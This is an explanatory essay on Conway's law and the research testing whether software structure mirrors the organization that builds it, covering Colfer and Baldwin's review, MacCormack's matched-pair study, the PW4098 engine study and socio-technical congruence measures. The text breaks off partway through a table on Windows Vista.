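# Conway's law and who understands a system built by many teams

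## What did Conway claim, and why should it be true?

In *How Do Committees Invent?*, the computer programmer Melvin Conway (1968) argued that any organization that designs a system is "constrained to produce designs which are copies" of the way its own people communicate. This claim is known as Conway's law. For example, if three groups of engineers build a product, it will tend to have three main parts, which join where the groups talk to one another. Conway used "system" broadly to mean any whole that people make out of diverse parts, including a weapon, a law or a theory of why an airplane crashed.

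According to Conway, the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper on the grounds that he had not proved his thesis. *Datamation*, a magazine for the computer industry, printed it in April 1968. Fred Brooks later cited it as "Conway's Law" in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects, and people have used that name since.

Software engineers mostly cite the law when they argue about how to arrange teams, but it also raises the question of who understands the system. If each group designs one part and talks only to its neighbors, somebody presumably understands each part, but it is much less clear that anybody understands the whole. That question arises for any large system, including advanced AI if its makers build it as many separate services.

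### An online shop, and some terms

*Security Strategies for Microservices-based Application Systems* (Chandramouli, 2019), a draft guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a small online shop that displays a catalog, takes orders, prepares shipments and invoices customers. Each of these jobs can be a module, a part of a system with many dependencies inside it and few on other parts. Order processing must pass shipping the items and address for each order, so the two modules need an interface, the agreed way for one part of a system to call on another. The agreement covers mostly routine details, such as which field holds the postal code and what happens when an item is out of stock, but either side can break the shop by changing them alone.

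Programmers can combine these modules into a monolith, an application that they build and deploy as one program. In the monolithic shop, order processing calls shipping inside the program and waits for it to finish, and programmers who want invoicing to accept debit cards must recompile and redeploy the entire application. They can instead make each module a service, which is a program that runs separately and that other programs use through an interface. A small service is called a microservice. Order processing then contacts shipping over the network, and the programmers who add debit cards redeploy only invoicing. As Chandramouli points out, a monolith can have good modules too, so programmers can divide a system into modules without dividing it into services.

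In Chandramouli's comparison, a single team handles each microservice from development to deployment. Similarly, the web page *What are microservices?* describes an arrangement in which a small team often "owns" each service. Here, an owner is the person or team that others expect to understand, change and answer for part of a system or one of its behaviors. An owner may not be able to do all three. For example, a team may hold the only right to change code that its members no longer understand.

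### From a first concept to a finished design

Conway began with the steps people follow to design a system. First they set boundaries based on what the sponsor wants and what is possible. Then they choose a preliminary concept of the system, because they need one before they can divide the work. They organize themselves and delegate tasks according to that concept. The groups then coordinate, and finally combine their partial designs into one.

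Delegation was the step that interested Conway most. Whoever draws up the teams has already made design decisions, knowingly or not, even though the task looks administrative. He wrote that there is "no such thing as a design group which is both organized and unbiased".

Suppose the best design for the shop would charge the customer's card when the parcel leaves the warehouse. Shipping would then have to notify invoicing. But the preliminary concept had invoicing take everything it needs from order processing, so nobody put the shipping and invoicing teams in touch. Without that channel, the two teams can't work out the better design, and probably neither ever thinks of it, even though no manager has forbidden it. Each further delegation rules out more designs, because it narrows what someone is free to look into.

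Conway allowed that teams could reorganize when they discover a better concept, but he did not expect much of this, because reorganizing looks indecisive and people find it painful and expensive to abandon something they have made. He put more value on coordination, which seems to lower the output of each individual in a small group but gives the groups their only chance of producing a single system.

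### Why every working interface needs an agreement

Conway argued for the law using a drawing of dots and lines. The dots are the parts of a system and the lines are the interfaces between them. The same kind of drawing can represent the organization, with dots for design groups and lines for channels of communication. He asked whether one drawing predicts the other.

Take any part $x$ of the system. Some group designed it; call that group $X$. Now take a second part $y$, designed by $Y$. If $x$ and $y$ exchange anything that matters to the working of the system, then $X$ and $Y$ must at some point have negotiated an interface and agreed on it, because parts do not fit each other by luck. So wherever the system has a line, the organization has one too. If $f$ is the rule that takes each part to the group that designed it, then

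$$x \text{ and } y \text{ share an interface} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \text{ and } f(y) \text{ communicate, or are the same group.}$$

Mathematicians call a structure-preserving map of this kind a homomorphism, and it need not be one-to-one. If the shop has one team for both shipping and invoicing, those two dots in the drawing of the system become one in the drawing of the organization, which has three dots instead of four. The two drawings are identical only when every part has its own group, a case Conway thought "not unusual".

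He also argued in the opposite direction: if $x$ and $y$ share no interface, their designers had nothing to negotiate, so no line joins $X$ and $Y$. This half is weaker, because people in the same company talk for all sorts of reasons. Even if they talked only about interfaces, the inference would fail wherever one group builds several parts. Suppose one team builds both order processing and invoicing. The catalog team talks to that team because orders need product names and prices, yet the catalog has no interface with invoicing. The collapsed drawing is still correct, but nobody can infer the system's interfaces from the organization chart. The argument therefore supports only the claim that each working interface has an agreement behind it, which is weaker than the word "copy" suggests.

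Matsutani, Ohmori and colleagues (2024), in *Conway's Law, Revised from a Mathematical Viewpoint*, restated the claim in graph theory and found two cases in which it rules out almost nothing. The first is a lone programmer. A strict homomorphism on a graph without loops cannot send two connected parts to the same dot, so they loosened the definition to allow communication inside a team. Under the looser definition, a system of any shape maps onto an organization of one, so a single gifted person, or a very small group, can build something as tangled as they like. The second is an organization with enough members in which everybody talks to everybody, since any pair of parts then has a channel available. The law constrains designs between these extremes, where there are too many people for one conversation and some channels are missing. If no suitable map exists from the system people want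 to the organization they have, they will build a truncated system that does fit, such as a version of the shop's system in which shipping never notifies invoicing.

Conway also noted in a footnote that the claim about negotiation "may be trivial", depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. Suppose the invoicing team connects the shop to a card company by following the company's published instructions, without speaking to anyone there. If reading a document counts as negotiating, no working interface could be a counterexample, and the law is true by definition. If only an exchange between people counts, the law is a substantive claim and this interface is an exception to it. Conway offered another reading, which can at least be tested against evidence. It rests on the observation that a design group will almost never compromise its own design to suit another group unless it absolutely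 has to.

Conway supported his claim with only two examples, which illustrate it but cannot show how often it holds. In one, a contract research organization had eight people to write two compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into instructions for the machine. It put five people on the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three on the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three. But the managers had divided the staff after estimating how hard each job would be, so a harder language might account for both the extra people and the extra phases. In the other example, two military services ordered to develop a common weapon system "produced a copy of their organization chart".

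### Why large systems come apart

The last part of Conway's paper, on size, bears most directly on who understands what. Conway observed that large systems tend to disintegrate during development, and he traced this to three steps. First, the designers see that the system will be big and put too many people on it. Ordinary management then breaks up communication among those people. Finally, because the system takes its structure from the organization, it breaks up too.

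In the first step, an initial designer is tempted to hand out tasks when the apparent complexity of the system approaches "his limits of comprehension". Conway called this the turning point, where the designer either succeeds, after a struggle, in making the system comprehensible or loses control of it. Schedules and budgets push him toward delegating, because a manager who misses a deadline looks negligent if he left money unspent, but can point to a hundred people at work as evidence that the problem was hard. Prestige also grows with the size of a department, and once a department exists, it will find something to design.

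The second step is arithmetic. Among $n$ people there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or roughly half the square of $n$. Eight people make 28 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Nobody can keep up that many conversations and do any work, so managers restrict them, typically by giving each person one superior and about seven subordinates. If a hundred people in such a hierarchy spoke only to their own superior and subordinates, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs would talk, or 2%. This is why Conway refused to treat two people working for a year as equal to a hundred people working for a week, though their wages are about the same. The two groups cannot have the same structure, so they will not design similar systems, and he expected the well-chosen pair to design the better one.

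Conway therefore advised organizing a design effort "according to the need for communication". He also advised keeping the organization lean and flexible enough to change along with the design concept, since the first concept is almost never the best one.

### Mirroring as a way to save attention

Management scholars independently reached much the same idea. In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) brought the versions together in a review of 142 studies and defined the idea more exactly than Conway did. Mirroring is a match between the technical dependencies in a system and the ties among the people who build it. A technical dependency exists when a change to one component may require a change to another. An organizational tie is a link that helps people coordinate. The obvious example is regular communication, but it is often fleeting and hard for researchers to observe.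 Colfer and Baldwin therefore also count a shared site, which makes talking easier, and a shared employer, which gives people a reason to cooperate and a boss who can settle disputes.

Their example has three tasks, and the only dependency is that Task 2 depends on Task 1. A mark in a row and column means that the task in that row depends on the task in that column.

| Technical dependencies | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
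|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | • | | |
| Task 2 | X | • | |
| Task 3 | | | • |

Now Alice takes Task 1, Bob Task 2 and Carol Task 3. The second matrix has the people on its diagonal and the ties between them in the other cells.

| Organizational ties | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Alice | | |
| Task 2 | Alice–Bob | Bob | |
| Task 3 | | | Carol |

If the hypothesis holds, the two matrices have entries in the same cells. In the shop, Alice might look after order processing, Bob shipping, and Carol the photographs in the catalog. When Alice changes how an order stores an address, Bob's labels may come out wrong, so he and Alice need a tie. Carol can replace every photograph without telling either of them.

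Colfer and Baldwin argue that people end up arranged like this because attention is scarce. People who work on interdependent tasks run into problems that they cannot solve alone, because each has to predict what the other will do in order to choose well. Talking takes time, so it makes sense to have many ties where there are many dependencies and few ties elsewhere. The pattern settles over time without anyone having to plan it, because people form ties when a problem requires them and let them lapse when the problem goes away. The explanation also implies, as Colfer and Baldwin note, that a simple system does not need mirroring, because people can easily understand it.

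The saving depends on what programmers call information hiding. David Parnas, a computer scientist, proposed in 1972 that each module should hide a design decision from the developers of other modules. Bob needs to know what form an order arrives in, but not how Alice checks stock or calculates a discount. He should not notice if she rewrites all of that code.

Mirroring works because nobody needs to know the whole system, but this also removes most of the reason to learn it. The designers who first make a system modular do need a wide view. Colfer and Baldwin, drawing on earlier work by Baldwin and Kim Clark, describe how these designers map the system's dependencies and work out what causes them before writing the rules that let each team ignore the rest. But the rules keep working after those designers have left. Some organizations keep a wider view on purpose, and some firms that assemble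 complex products know about more than they build, but the basic logic of mirroring gives them no reason to do so.

The designers may also have missed a dependency when they drew the map. Colfer and Baldwin warn that such latent dependencies can make a system fail when people divide it into modules too early. Suppose the invoicing team sends a bill each time a parcel goes out, assuming that each order is one parcel. The shipping team doesn't know this and starts splitting large orders into two parcels, so some customers pay twice. Shipping and invoicing depended on each other, but nobody had negotiated or drawn that dependency. Conway's argument gives no assurance about such dependencies, because it covers only the ones that work.

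### Four claims that go by one name

People who cite Conway's law may mean any of four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

1. Structures correspond. Ties among people are more likely where technical dependencies are present, and less likely where they are absent. Colfer and Baldwin call this the descriptive form of the hypothesis, and a correlation is enough to support it.
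2. Organization causes design. A company with different teams would have built a different shop.
3. Matching improves results. Systems whose structure matches the ties among their builders do well, and systems without the match do badly. This is Colfer and Baldwin's normative form, and a test of it needs some measure of performance as well as a measure of the match.
4. Somebody understands the system. This claim comes in two sizes, since it may refer to each part or to the whole.

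A match between the structure of a system and the structure of the organization that built it doesn't show which caused the other. The organization theorist James Thompson, writing in 1967 and apparently unaware of Conway, thought the work shaped the organization rather than the reverse, because a sensible organization puts people whose tasks depend on each other in one group. Colfer and Baldwin observe that management scholars tend to treat the technology as given and the organization as adjustable, while engineers tend to assume the opposite. Conway's account includes both directions, because a preliminary concept of the system shapes the teams before the teams shape the system. His advice also requires both, since telling managers to organize around the need for communication would be pointless if the organization were fixed.

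A system can match its teams exactly and still work badly, as the shop that charges too early does. Conway mostly treated the resemblance as a constraint on designers, while people who recommend mirroring treat it as a way to save effort, and it can be both.

The claim about understanding is the one people most often assume without argument. Conway's rule links each part to the group that designed it, but the members of that group may have left or forgotten why they chose as they did. The argument doesn't identify anyone who understands the whole. Every line in the drawing needs an agreement between two groups, and four teams can reach all the agreements a shop requires without any one person having read them all. When a customer complains of paying twice, the shipping team can correctly explain why it sent two parcels and the invoicing team why it sent two bills, even if nobody can explain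 how the two are connected.

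## Does software structure follow the organization that builds it?

In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) compared programs that do the same job but come from very different organizations, which is a better test of Conway's law than his own two examples. Software suits this kind of test because a tool can read the source code and list every dependency of a chosen type, which nobody can do with an engine. They measured how tangled each program is by its propagation cost, the average share of a system's elements that a change to one element could reach, directly or through a chain of dependencies.

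### How far a change can spread

MacCormack and colleagues illustrate the measure with six elements. A depends on B and C, B depends on D, C depends on E, and E depends on F. In the table below, an X means the element in that row depends directly on the element in that column. An "o" marks a dependency through a chain, and the dots show that each element counts as depending on itself.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
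|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | • | X | X | o | o | o |
| B | | • | | X | | |
| C | | | • | | X | o |
| D | | | | • | | |
| E | | | | | • | X |
| F | | | | | | • |

Each column shows which elements a change can affect. A programmer who changes F may have to change E, which uses F, then C, which uses E, and finally A. Column F therefore has four filled cells, counting F itself. Column A has only one, because no other element uses A.

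Matrix multiplication finds the chains. Let $M$ have a 1 wherever the table has an X, and a 0 everywhere else. Then $M^2$ picks out the pairs that are two steps apart (A–D, A–E and C–F), $M^3$ picks out the one pair that is three steps apart (A–F), and all higher powers are zero. The identity matrix $I$ supplies the dots, so the full table is

$$V = I + M + M^2 + M^3.$$

It has $6 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 15$ filled cells out of 36, which gives a propagation cost of 42%. In a larger system, several chains may join the same two elements, but the pair still fills only one cell.

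Suppose a programmer rewrites C so that it no longer needs E. The X at C–E disappears, and so do the entries at A–E, A–F and C–F, because those chains all ran through C's dependency on E. That leaves 11 filled cells out of 36, or 31%. Removing one of the five direct dependencies eliminated four of the nine links between different elements. A count of direct dependencies can therefore be a poor guide to how far a change will spread.

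In the real programs, the elements are source files, and managers also assign programming work by file. One file depends on another if it calls a function in that file. This definition leaves out other kinds of dependency. In the online shop, the invoicing team assumed that every order was one parcel, and that assumption would not have appeared in any list of function calls.

### The same product from two kinds of organization

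MacCormack and colleagues paired open-source programs, whose source code anyone may read and change, with programs of the same type from firms or small dedicated teams. They describe the open-source communities as loosely coupled because contributors are mostly volunteers with different aims, employers and countries, and nobody has formal authority over them. In a tightly coupled organization, a small full-time team shares a goal, a site and a boss. MacCormack and colleagues expected the loosely coupled organizations to build more modular products.

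| Product type | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled | Lines of code per file (loose / tight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash 7.7% | MyBooks 47.1% | 613 / 1,563 |
| Word processor | AbiWord 8.3% | StarWriter 41.8% | 390 / 936 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric 23.6% | StarCalc 54.3% | 804 / 797 |
| Operating system | Linux 7.2% | Solaris 22.6% | 666 / 572 |
| Operating system, smaller | Linux 7.2% | XNU 24.8% | 726 / 677 |
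| Database | MySQL 11.3% | Berkeley DB 43.2% | 213 / 540 |

The percentages are propagation costs, and the open-source product had the lower one every time. GnuCash and MyBooks have about 470 source files each. The GnuCash credits list 138 contributors, whose email addresses suggest 76 organizations in 27 countries. A handful of programmers at one location wrote MyBooks. A change to an average file could reach about 36 files in GnuCash and 222 in MyBooks. This sixfold gap is the largest in the table, although MacCormack and colleagues report a maximum factor of eight.

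The tightly coupled products are set apart by how their dependencies chain together, not simply by how many they have. StarCalc has a lower density of direct dependencies than Gnumeric but more than twice its propagation cost. People find these chains hard to see. MacCormack and colleagues report that the commercial managers they work with almost always think their designs are highly modular, even though the links between files show otherwise.

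Gnumeric also has by far the highest propagation cost of the open-source programs, so MacCormack and colleagues checked who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the changes, and four people had made about 70%. For the Apache web server, an open-source program with a propagation cost below 1%, the top contributor made less than 7% of the changes and the top four less than 25%. Gnumeric's organization was therefore much tighter than one would expect from its open-source license, which fits the hypothesis. But they looked for this explanation after seeing the high propagation cost, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

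The results are compatible with Conway's argument. Volunteers who seldom talk cannot negotiate many interfaces, so their program should have few connections between its parts. In a small team at one site, everybody can talk to everybody, so the law rules out almost no software structures, as Matsutani and colleagues showed. The law is consistent with such a team writing a program as tangled as MyBooks, but it doesn't explain why they would.

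### Other explanations for the gap

Five product types is a small sample. If each kind of organization were equally likely to produce the more modular program, the open-source program would be more modular in all five pairs about 3% of the time. But MacCormack and colleagues could not choose programs at random, because they needed large, widely used open-source projects and matching programs whose code they could read.

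Firms rarely show researchers their code, so most programs in the "tightly coupled" column are ones whose code later became public. Sun Microsystems bought the maker of StarWriter and StarCalc and opened their code, and later opened much of Solaris. Apple released XNU. MacCormack and colleagues used the first open release of such products as a stand-in for what the firm had built. That seems reasonable, though a firm may tidy or remove code before releasing it. Berkeley DB already had an open-source license during its development, but it counts as tightly coupled because a few people worked on it closely together. The study is therefore better evidence about small teams and large communities than about commercial and open-source software.

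Differences in file length may exaggerate the gap, because a longer file has more room for calls to other files. In the three of the six comparisons with the largest ratios of propagation cost, the tightly coupled organization's files are roughly two and a half times as long as the community's. MacCormack and colleagues judged that differences in file size were too inconsistent to explain the results. File length can't be the whole explanation, since in the other three comparisons the files are about equally long and the tightly coupled product still has 2.3 to 3.4 times the propagation cost.

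Timing could matter too, because open-source projects often start after a type of product has matured, when people know more about how to build it. The MyBooks code dates from the early 1990s, while GnuCash began only in 1997. Linux and Solaris are a fairer comparison because they appeared within about a year of each other and both drew on the older UNIX. Solaris has nearly twice as many files and presumably does more, but propagation cost tends to stay level or fall as a program grows, so the larger size of Solaris should, if anything, have lowered it. The gap in propagation cost is much the same between XNU and the smaller version of Linux, which are about the same size.

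Finally, the two kinds of organization differ in their goals, membership, authority and location. MacCormack and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of these differences. A firm that wants more modular code would not learn from this study whether to move its programmers to different cities or give them less supervision.

### What 142 studies found

The matched-pair study is one of the 142 in Colfer and Baldwin's review. Of these, 68 examined whether ties and dependencies match, and the other 74 examined the performance of matched and unmatched organizations. The table covers the first group.

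| Setting | Studies | Strong support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Within a firm | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| All industries and firms | 50 | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

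Mirroring is evidently common among firms. However, the percentages are shares of studies, so they do not mean that 70% of systems mirror the organizations that built them. A study of one project counts as much as a study of a whole industry. Colfer and Baldwin also acknowledge that they had to use their own judgment to classify the results, and their search ended in mid-2015.

The support is also weaker for software than for products in general. Three of the four studies of firms that did not support mirroring concerned software, although most of the software firms in the sample did show it. More than half of the studies of open collaborative projects found no mirroring, and most of those projects were software.

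Open-source software supports the hypothesis in the matched-pair study and counts against it in the review, but the two results rest on different measurements. The matched-pair study measures propagation cost, which depends only on the product. If six people each maintain one of the six elements and then swap jobs, the propagation cost is still 42%. The review looks at mirroring, which compares the product with the people who build it. If Alice maintains C and Bob maintains E, mirroring would require a tie between them, because C depends on E. Whether they have one doesn't affect the propagation cost.

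A program can be highly modular even if its contributors pay little attention to module boundaries. In a 2006 study included in the review, Spinellis found developers in different parts of the world contributing to the same module of FreeBSD, an operating system, on the same day. In other projects, a few core developers work on many modules. Some contributors coordinate without talking to anyone: they read the current code, change it, submit the change and see what happens. If the change does damage, somebody can restore the earlier version. Colfer and Baldwin call this stigmergy, a term for the way social insects coordinate through what they have built. It works best when changes do not spread far, so the low propagation cost that supports the hypothesis in the first study also helps volunteers work without the ties that researchers look for in the second kind of study.

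Four of the five studies of open projects that Colfer and Baldwin classed as supportive were about modular code, and only one found that communication followed dependencies. Without those four, strong support falls from 5 of 18 studies to 1 of 14. Colfer and Baldwin also labeled one of the ten negative studies as flawed, so the true balance is uncertain, but there is little evidence that open-source contributors arrange themselves to match the code.

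*Product and Organizational Modularity* compared papers that reached opposite conclusions about mirroring. Differences in industry, measures and level of analysis did not explain the disagreement, which the paper attributes to the circumstances of particular firms. One such circumstance may be whether the design is stable. In *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis*, Cabigiosu and Camuffo (2012) studied 100 components and supply relationships at three makers of air conditioners. Firms shared less information with the suppliers of loosely coupled components, as mirroring predicts, provided that the component's design was stable. Leo (2022), in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, noted growing evidence against mirroring and proposed that customers' demands can weaken it, for instance when a firm adopts a modular design that is standard across its industry.

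### Where the expected conversations did not happen

The review's categories show how often ties matched dependencies, but not which ties were missing. Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, looked for the missing ties in the development of a commercial jet engine, the Pratt & Whitney PW4098. Design experts told them which of the engine's 54 components depended on which others, for example because one transferred vibration to another. The firm had one team for each component, and the researchers asked members of each team where they went for technical information. They put the dependencies in one matrix and the teams' answers in another, then laid one over the other, as one could with the two tables for Alice, Bob and Carol.

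| | Components share an interface | No known interface |
|---|---|---|
| Teams communicated | 349 | 74 |
| Teams did not communicate | 220 | 2,219 |

The table counts each pair of teams twice, because team 1 may need information from team 2 but not the reverse. The two matrices agree in 90% of cases, but most of that agreement comes from teams that had no known interface and didn't communicate. Teams communicated about 61% of the known interfaces, but in only 3% of the cases without one, so dependencies clearly predict communication. Still, 220 of the 569 known interfaces (39%) had no matching direct communication.

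Conversations were missing more often between groups than within them. Pratt & Whitney had sorted the component teams into eight groups, one for each main system of the engine. For 52% of the interfaces between groups, the teams did not communicate. That was still a lower rate than Sosa and colleagues expected after accounting for how strongly both interfaces and conversations cluster within groups.

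The neglected interfaces included important ones. Over the whole engine, teams neglected 47% of weak interfaces and 28% of strong ones, where a strong interface involves several kinds of dependency and has a large effect on the other component. But in the statistical analysis, strength reduced neglect no more across group boundaries than within groups. Engineers confirmed in later interviews that they had mistaken many strong interfaces with other groups for weak ones, perhaps because they didn't know how the distant components worked.

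Some of the missing communication was harmless, because within a group a third team often passed the information on. The firm also kept a shared requirements document, which teams updated regularly, to make the groups talk. In two cases it seems to have had the opposite effect. The teams kept to the written requirements and saw no need to meet, so they missed loads that passed between their components but were not listed in the document. Two of the program's major setbacks came from strong interfaces that teams in different groups had missed. One led to badly damaged hardware in early tests, and the other shortened the life of a critical part, which nobody discovered until the first engines had entered service.

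The 74 conversations without a known interface included some between groups, and many of these concerned dependencies that the design experts had not identified. For example, a turbine team realized that it needed to meet a fan team because a planned test of the fan would send high loads through the whole engine. If the organization had permitted only the conversations on the experts' map, it would have lost this chance to correct the map. A mismatch between conversations and known dependencies can therefore be a sign that people are learning how the system works.

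The study covered one engine at one firm, and its findings may not apply to software, because heat and vibration can cross a boundary that nobody designed them to cross, while a function call has to appear in the code. Sosa and colleagues also left out six integration teams, whose job was to make the engine work as a whole and who talked to almost everybody. Some of the 220 gaps may have been less serious than they look because one of these teams was handling them.

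### Why mismatches grow

The jet-engine study covers one period of development, while *Why Do Product and Organizational Architectures Misalign?* (2017), a conference abstract, follows a piece of business software over 60 months and 13 versions. It examines cases where modules depended on each other but their engineers had no organizational tie. These mismatches increased when engineers worked at different sites and as the deadline for a new version approached. Both results make sense if ties take time and attention, since ties between sites take more of both and engineers have less to spare near a deadline.

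The findings about the type of work are harder to interpret. Mismatches increased with routine tasks, perhaps because engineers don't think routine changes need discussion. But this result relied on the engineers' own view of which parts belonged together. When the researchers used an algorithm to derive the modules from the software, mismatches increased with innovative tasks. They suggest that engineers don't fully understand the modules and so concentrate on the wrong dependencies. If so, any test that relies on insiders to map the system, as Sosa and colleagues did, may overlook some of the worst mismatches, because the people who didn't talk to each other also didn't see that they needed to.

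### Does the organization shape the product, or the reverse?

Much of the evidence for mirroring is equally consistent with the product having shaped the organization, and some of it favors that explanation. Pratt & Whitney's new engine was a variant of an earlier one, so the firm already knew the main parts when it set up teams to match them. Sosa and colleagues claim only an association, though they believe that the interfaces mostly drove the communication. In all seven industry studies in Colfer and Baldwin's table, the product design became more modular first, and the industry then broke up as specialized firms began to sell the modules.

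The matched pairs are the best evidence here that organization shapes software, as Conway claimed, because each pair holds the type of product roughly constant while the organization varies. But MacCormack and colleagues give two explanations for their result. One is that the structure emerges unplanned. Programmers at one site solve problems face to face and use what they know about each other's modules to make the program run better, so connections between modules accumulate. Volunteers who never meet make fewer connections. The other explanation is that designers choose the structure deliberately. A firm competing on speed or features may see little benefit in modularity, while the founder of an open-source project needs it to attract volunteers, who will not contribute to something they can't understand.

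They also raise a third possibility, that a program's structure determines which organization grows around it, because volunteers choose which projects to join. Suppose founders post a hundred new programs online, some modular and some tangled, and volunteers join only the modular ones. A researcher who then compares large, successful open-source projects with commercial programs will find the open-source ones more modular, even if no organization influenced a design.

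It is hard to tell whether Gnumeric's organization shaped its design or the reverse. The number of people contributing each year fell from a peak of more than 50 to between 10 and 15. MacCormack and colleagues treat the small group of developers as a reason for the program's tangled design. In a footnote, though, they suggest that the tangled design may have been a major reason for the decline, since newcomers had to understand far more of Gnumeric than of other open-source programs before they could safely change anything. Both could be true, in which case the loss of developers and the tangled design would have made each other worse.

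Organizations can also deliberately design software that departs from their own structure. When open-source developers rejected the code of the Mozilla web browser as too complex, a team at the software firm Netscape made it more modular without changing what it did. Colfer and Baldwin count this among four cases that contradict Conway's claim that organizations are "constrained" to copy their own structure. They add that such efforts go against a firm's natural tendencies, and that within firms, modules that exist in theory very often collapse into one large interconnected system. The Netscape team was still fitting the design to an organization, but that organization was the community it hoped to attract. *Towards a Reverse Mirroring Hypothesis* proposes as a general rule that the organization a firm wants influences the product design it chooses.

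The balance between these causes probably shifts as a program ages. When Linus Torvalds released the first version of Linux in 1991, it had 45 components, and his own choices mattered most. Twenty years later, other people had written 95% of the code. MacCormack and colleagues think that by then the design reflected much more of how those people were organized.

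## Do systems suffer when teams and dependencies do not line up?

Missed interfaces caused two setbacks on the PW4098 jet engine, but one project can't show how much harm missing conversations usually do. Researchers therefore check whether work is faster or failures are fewer when people coordinate better around dependencies. The usual measure is socio-technical congruence, the share of the coordination required by technical dependencies that actually takes place.

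### Computing congruence

Suppose four teams, A, B, C and D, each own one service. Dependencies between the services require four pairs of teams to coordinate, and three pairs talk.

| Pair | Needs to coordinate | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | yes | yes |
| B–C | yes | no |
| C–D | yes | yes |
| A–D | yes | no |
| A–C | no | yes |
| B–D | no | no |

Two of the four required pairs talk, so congruence is 50%. The conversation between A and C doesn't affect the score, because the calculation includes only required pairs. A company where everybody talks to everybody therefore scores 100%, even if many of those conversations waste time.

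Nobody has a ready-made list of required pairs for a large project. Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013), in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, derive one from the records that programmers leave as they work. The matrix $T_A$ has a row for each developer and a column for each source file, and shows who modified what. The matrix $T_D$ has a row and a column for each file, and counts how often each pair of files changed together in earlier tasks. Multiplying them gives the coordination requirements:

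$$C_R = T_A \, T_D \, T_A^{\mathsf T}.$$

Here $T_A^{\mathsf T}$ is $T_A$ with its rows and columns swapped. The entry for developers $i$ and $j$ is the number of times files $k$ and $l$ changed together, summed over all pairs where $i$ worked on $k$ and $j$ worked on $l$. If Alice modified the file that stores orders, Bob modified the file that prints labels, and those files have changed together five times, that pair of files adds 5 to the entry for Alice and Bob.

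Another matrix, $C_A$, records who actually coordinated with whom. Congruence compares the two, leaving out the diagonal because nobody needs a meeting with themselves:

$$\text{congruence} = \frac{\text{number of cells above zero in both } C_R \text{ and } C_A}{\text{number of cells above zero in } C_R}.$$

In the example, each team works only on its own service, so $T_A$ is the identity matrix and $C_R$ equals $T_D$. Each pair of teams fills two cells, so the fraction is 4/8, again 50%.

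The formula depends only on whether each cell is above zero. *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence* points out that the original measure therefore treats all links as equal. Two developers whose files changed together once count as much as two whose files change together every week, and one short message can satisfy the need to coordinate in either case.

Files can change together without calling each other. Cataldo and Herbsleb found in earlier work that joint changes predicted coordination needs better than references in the code did. If programmers at the online shop repeatedly had to change the shipping and invoicing files together, the record of changes would show a link that a list of function calls would not.

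### Speed and failures at two firms

Cataldo, Wagstrom and Herbsleb reported in 2006 that congruence shortened development time, and that the most productive developers achieved more congruence by changing how they used electronic communication. Cataldo and Herbsleb later compared two firms. One was a young company with a data storage product and 114 developers in eight teams at three North American sites. The other was an established multinational that made car software, with 380 developers in 37 teams at eight sites in Europe and India.

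Both firms divided work into modification requests, each for a task such as fixing a defect or adding a feature. Cataldo and Herbsleb counted two developers as coordinating if they were on the same team, and in a separate measure, if they worked at the same site. These measures show only that the developers had an opportunity to talk. For the storage company, Cataldo and Herbsleb could also check whether both developers had commented on the request, and whether they had discussed it in the company's chat channels.

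Requests with higher congruence took less time to finish, whichever of the available measures of congruence was used at each firm. This held after Cataldo and Herbsleb allowed for the size of the change, the developers' experience, the teams' workload and whether the work spanned several sites. Each measure had a small effect by itself, but together they made congruence the second most important factor in shortening work at the storage company and the third at the car-software firm, behind various kinds of experience.

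A request that crosses team boundaries may be harder, in which case it would have low team-based congruence and take longer even if everybody involved talked. The result for comments is harder to explain by difficulty. People have more time to comment on a long, hard request, which on its own would make high congruence go with slow work, but Cataldo and Herbsleb found that high congruence went with faster work.

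They also asked whether programmers later had to modify a file to fix a field defect, meaning one reported after release. At the car-software firm, defects rarely survived until release because they could force a recall, so the researchers used defects from final testing instead. At the storage company, the estimated probability that a file would need such a fix was 18.6% lower at the highest team-based congruence in the data (42%) than at the lowest (16%). At the car-software firm, congruence ranged much more widely, from 1% to 89%, but the probability was only 7.6% lower at the highest level than at the lowest.

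Congruence was associated with failures, but much less strongly than one feature of the code was. For each file, Cataldo and Herbsleb measured how densely the files linked to it were linked to one another. Moving from the lowest to the highest density was associated with a 71.6% lower probability of failure at the storage company and a 90.4% lower probability at the car-software firm.

Each component at both firms belonged to a single team, but developers still had to coordinate across teams. In an average month, a developer at the storage company needed to coordinate with about 27 people, three of them new since the month before. At the car-software firm, it was about 26 people, five of them new. Team-based congruence fell at both firms as the systems aged, because new dependencies often crossed the boundaries managers had drawn earlier.

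At the storage company, 18 of the 114 developers made half of all modifications. Their tasks crossed team boundaries more than other developers' tasks, and over time they became good at reaching the right colleagues through chat and comments. The other developers never achieved high congruence in those channels. A small group may therefore have held the knowledge of how the parts connected, although the study did not test what anyone knew.

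### What predicted failures in Windows Vista

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, used Microsoft's organization chart instead of records of who talked to whom. They studied 3,404 Windows Vista binaries, which are compiled files such as programs or libraries of shared functions. The binaries contained more than 50 million lines of code, and several thousand engineers had worked on them.

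The researchers described each binary with eight measures. The last column below gives the values in their made-up example, a company of 100 people divided into three organizations.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Current employees who edited the binary | 32 |
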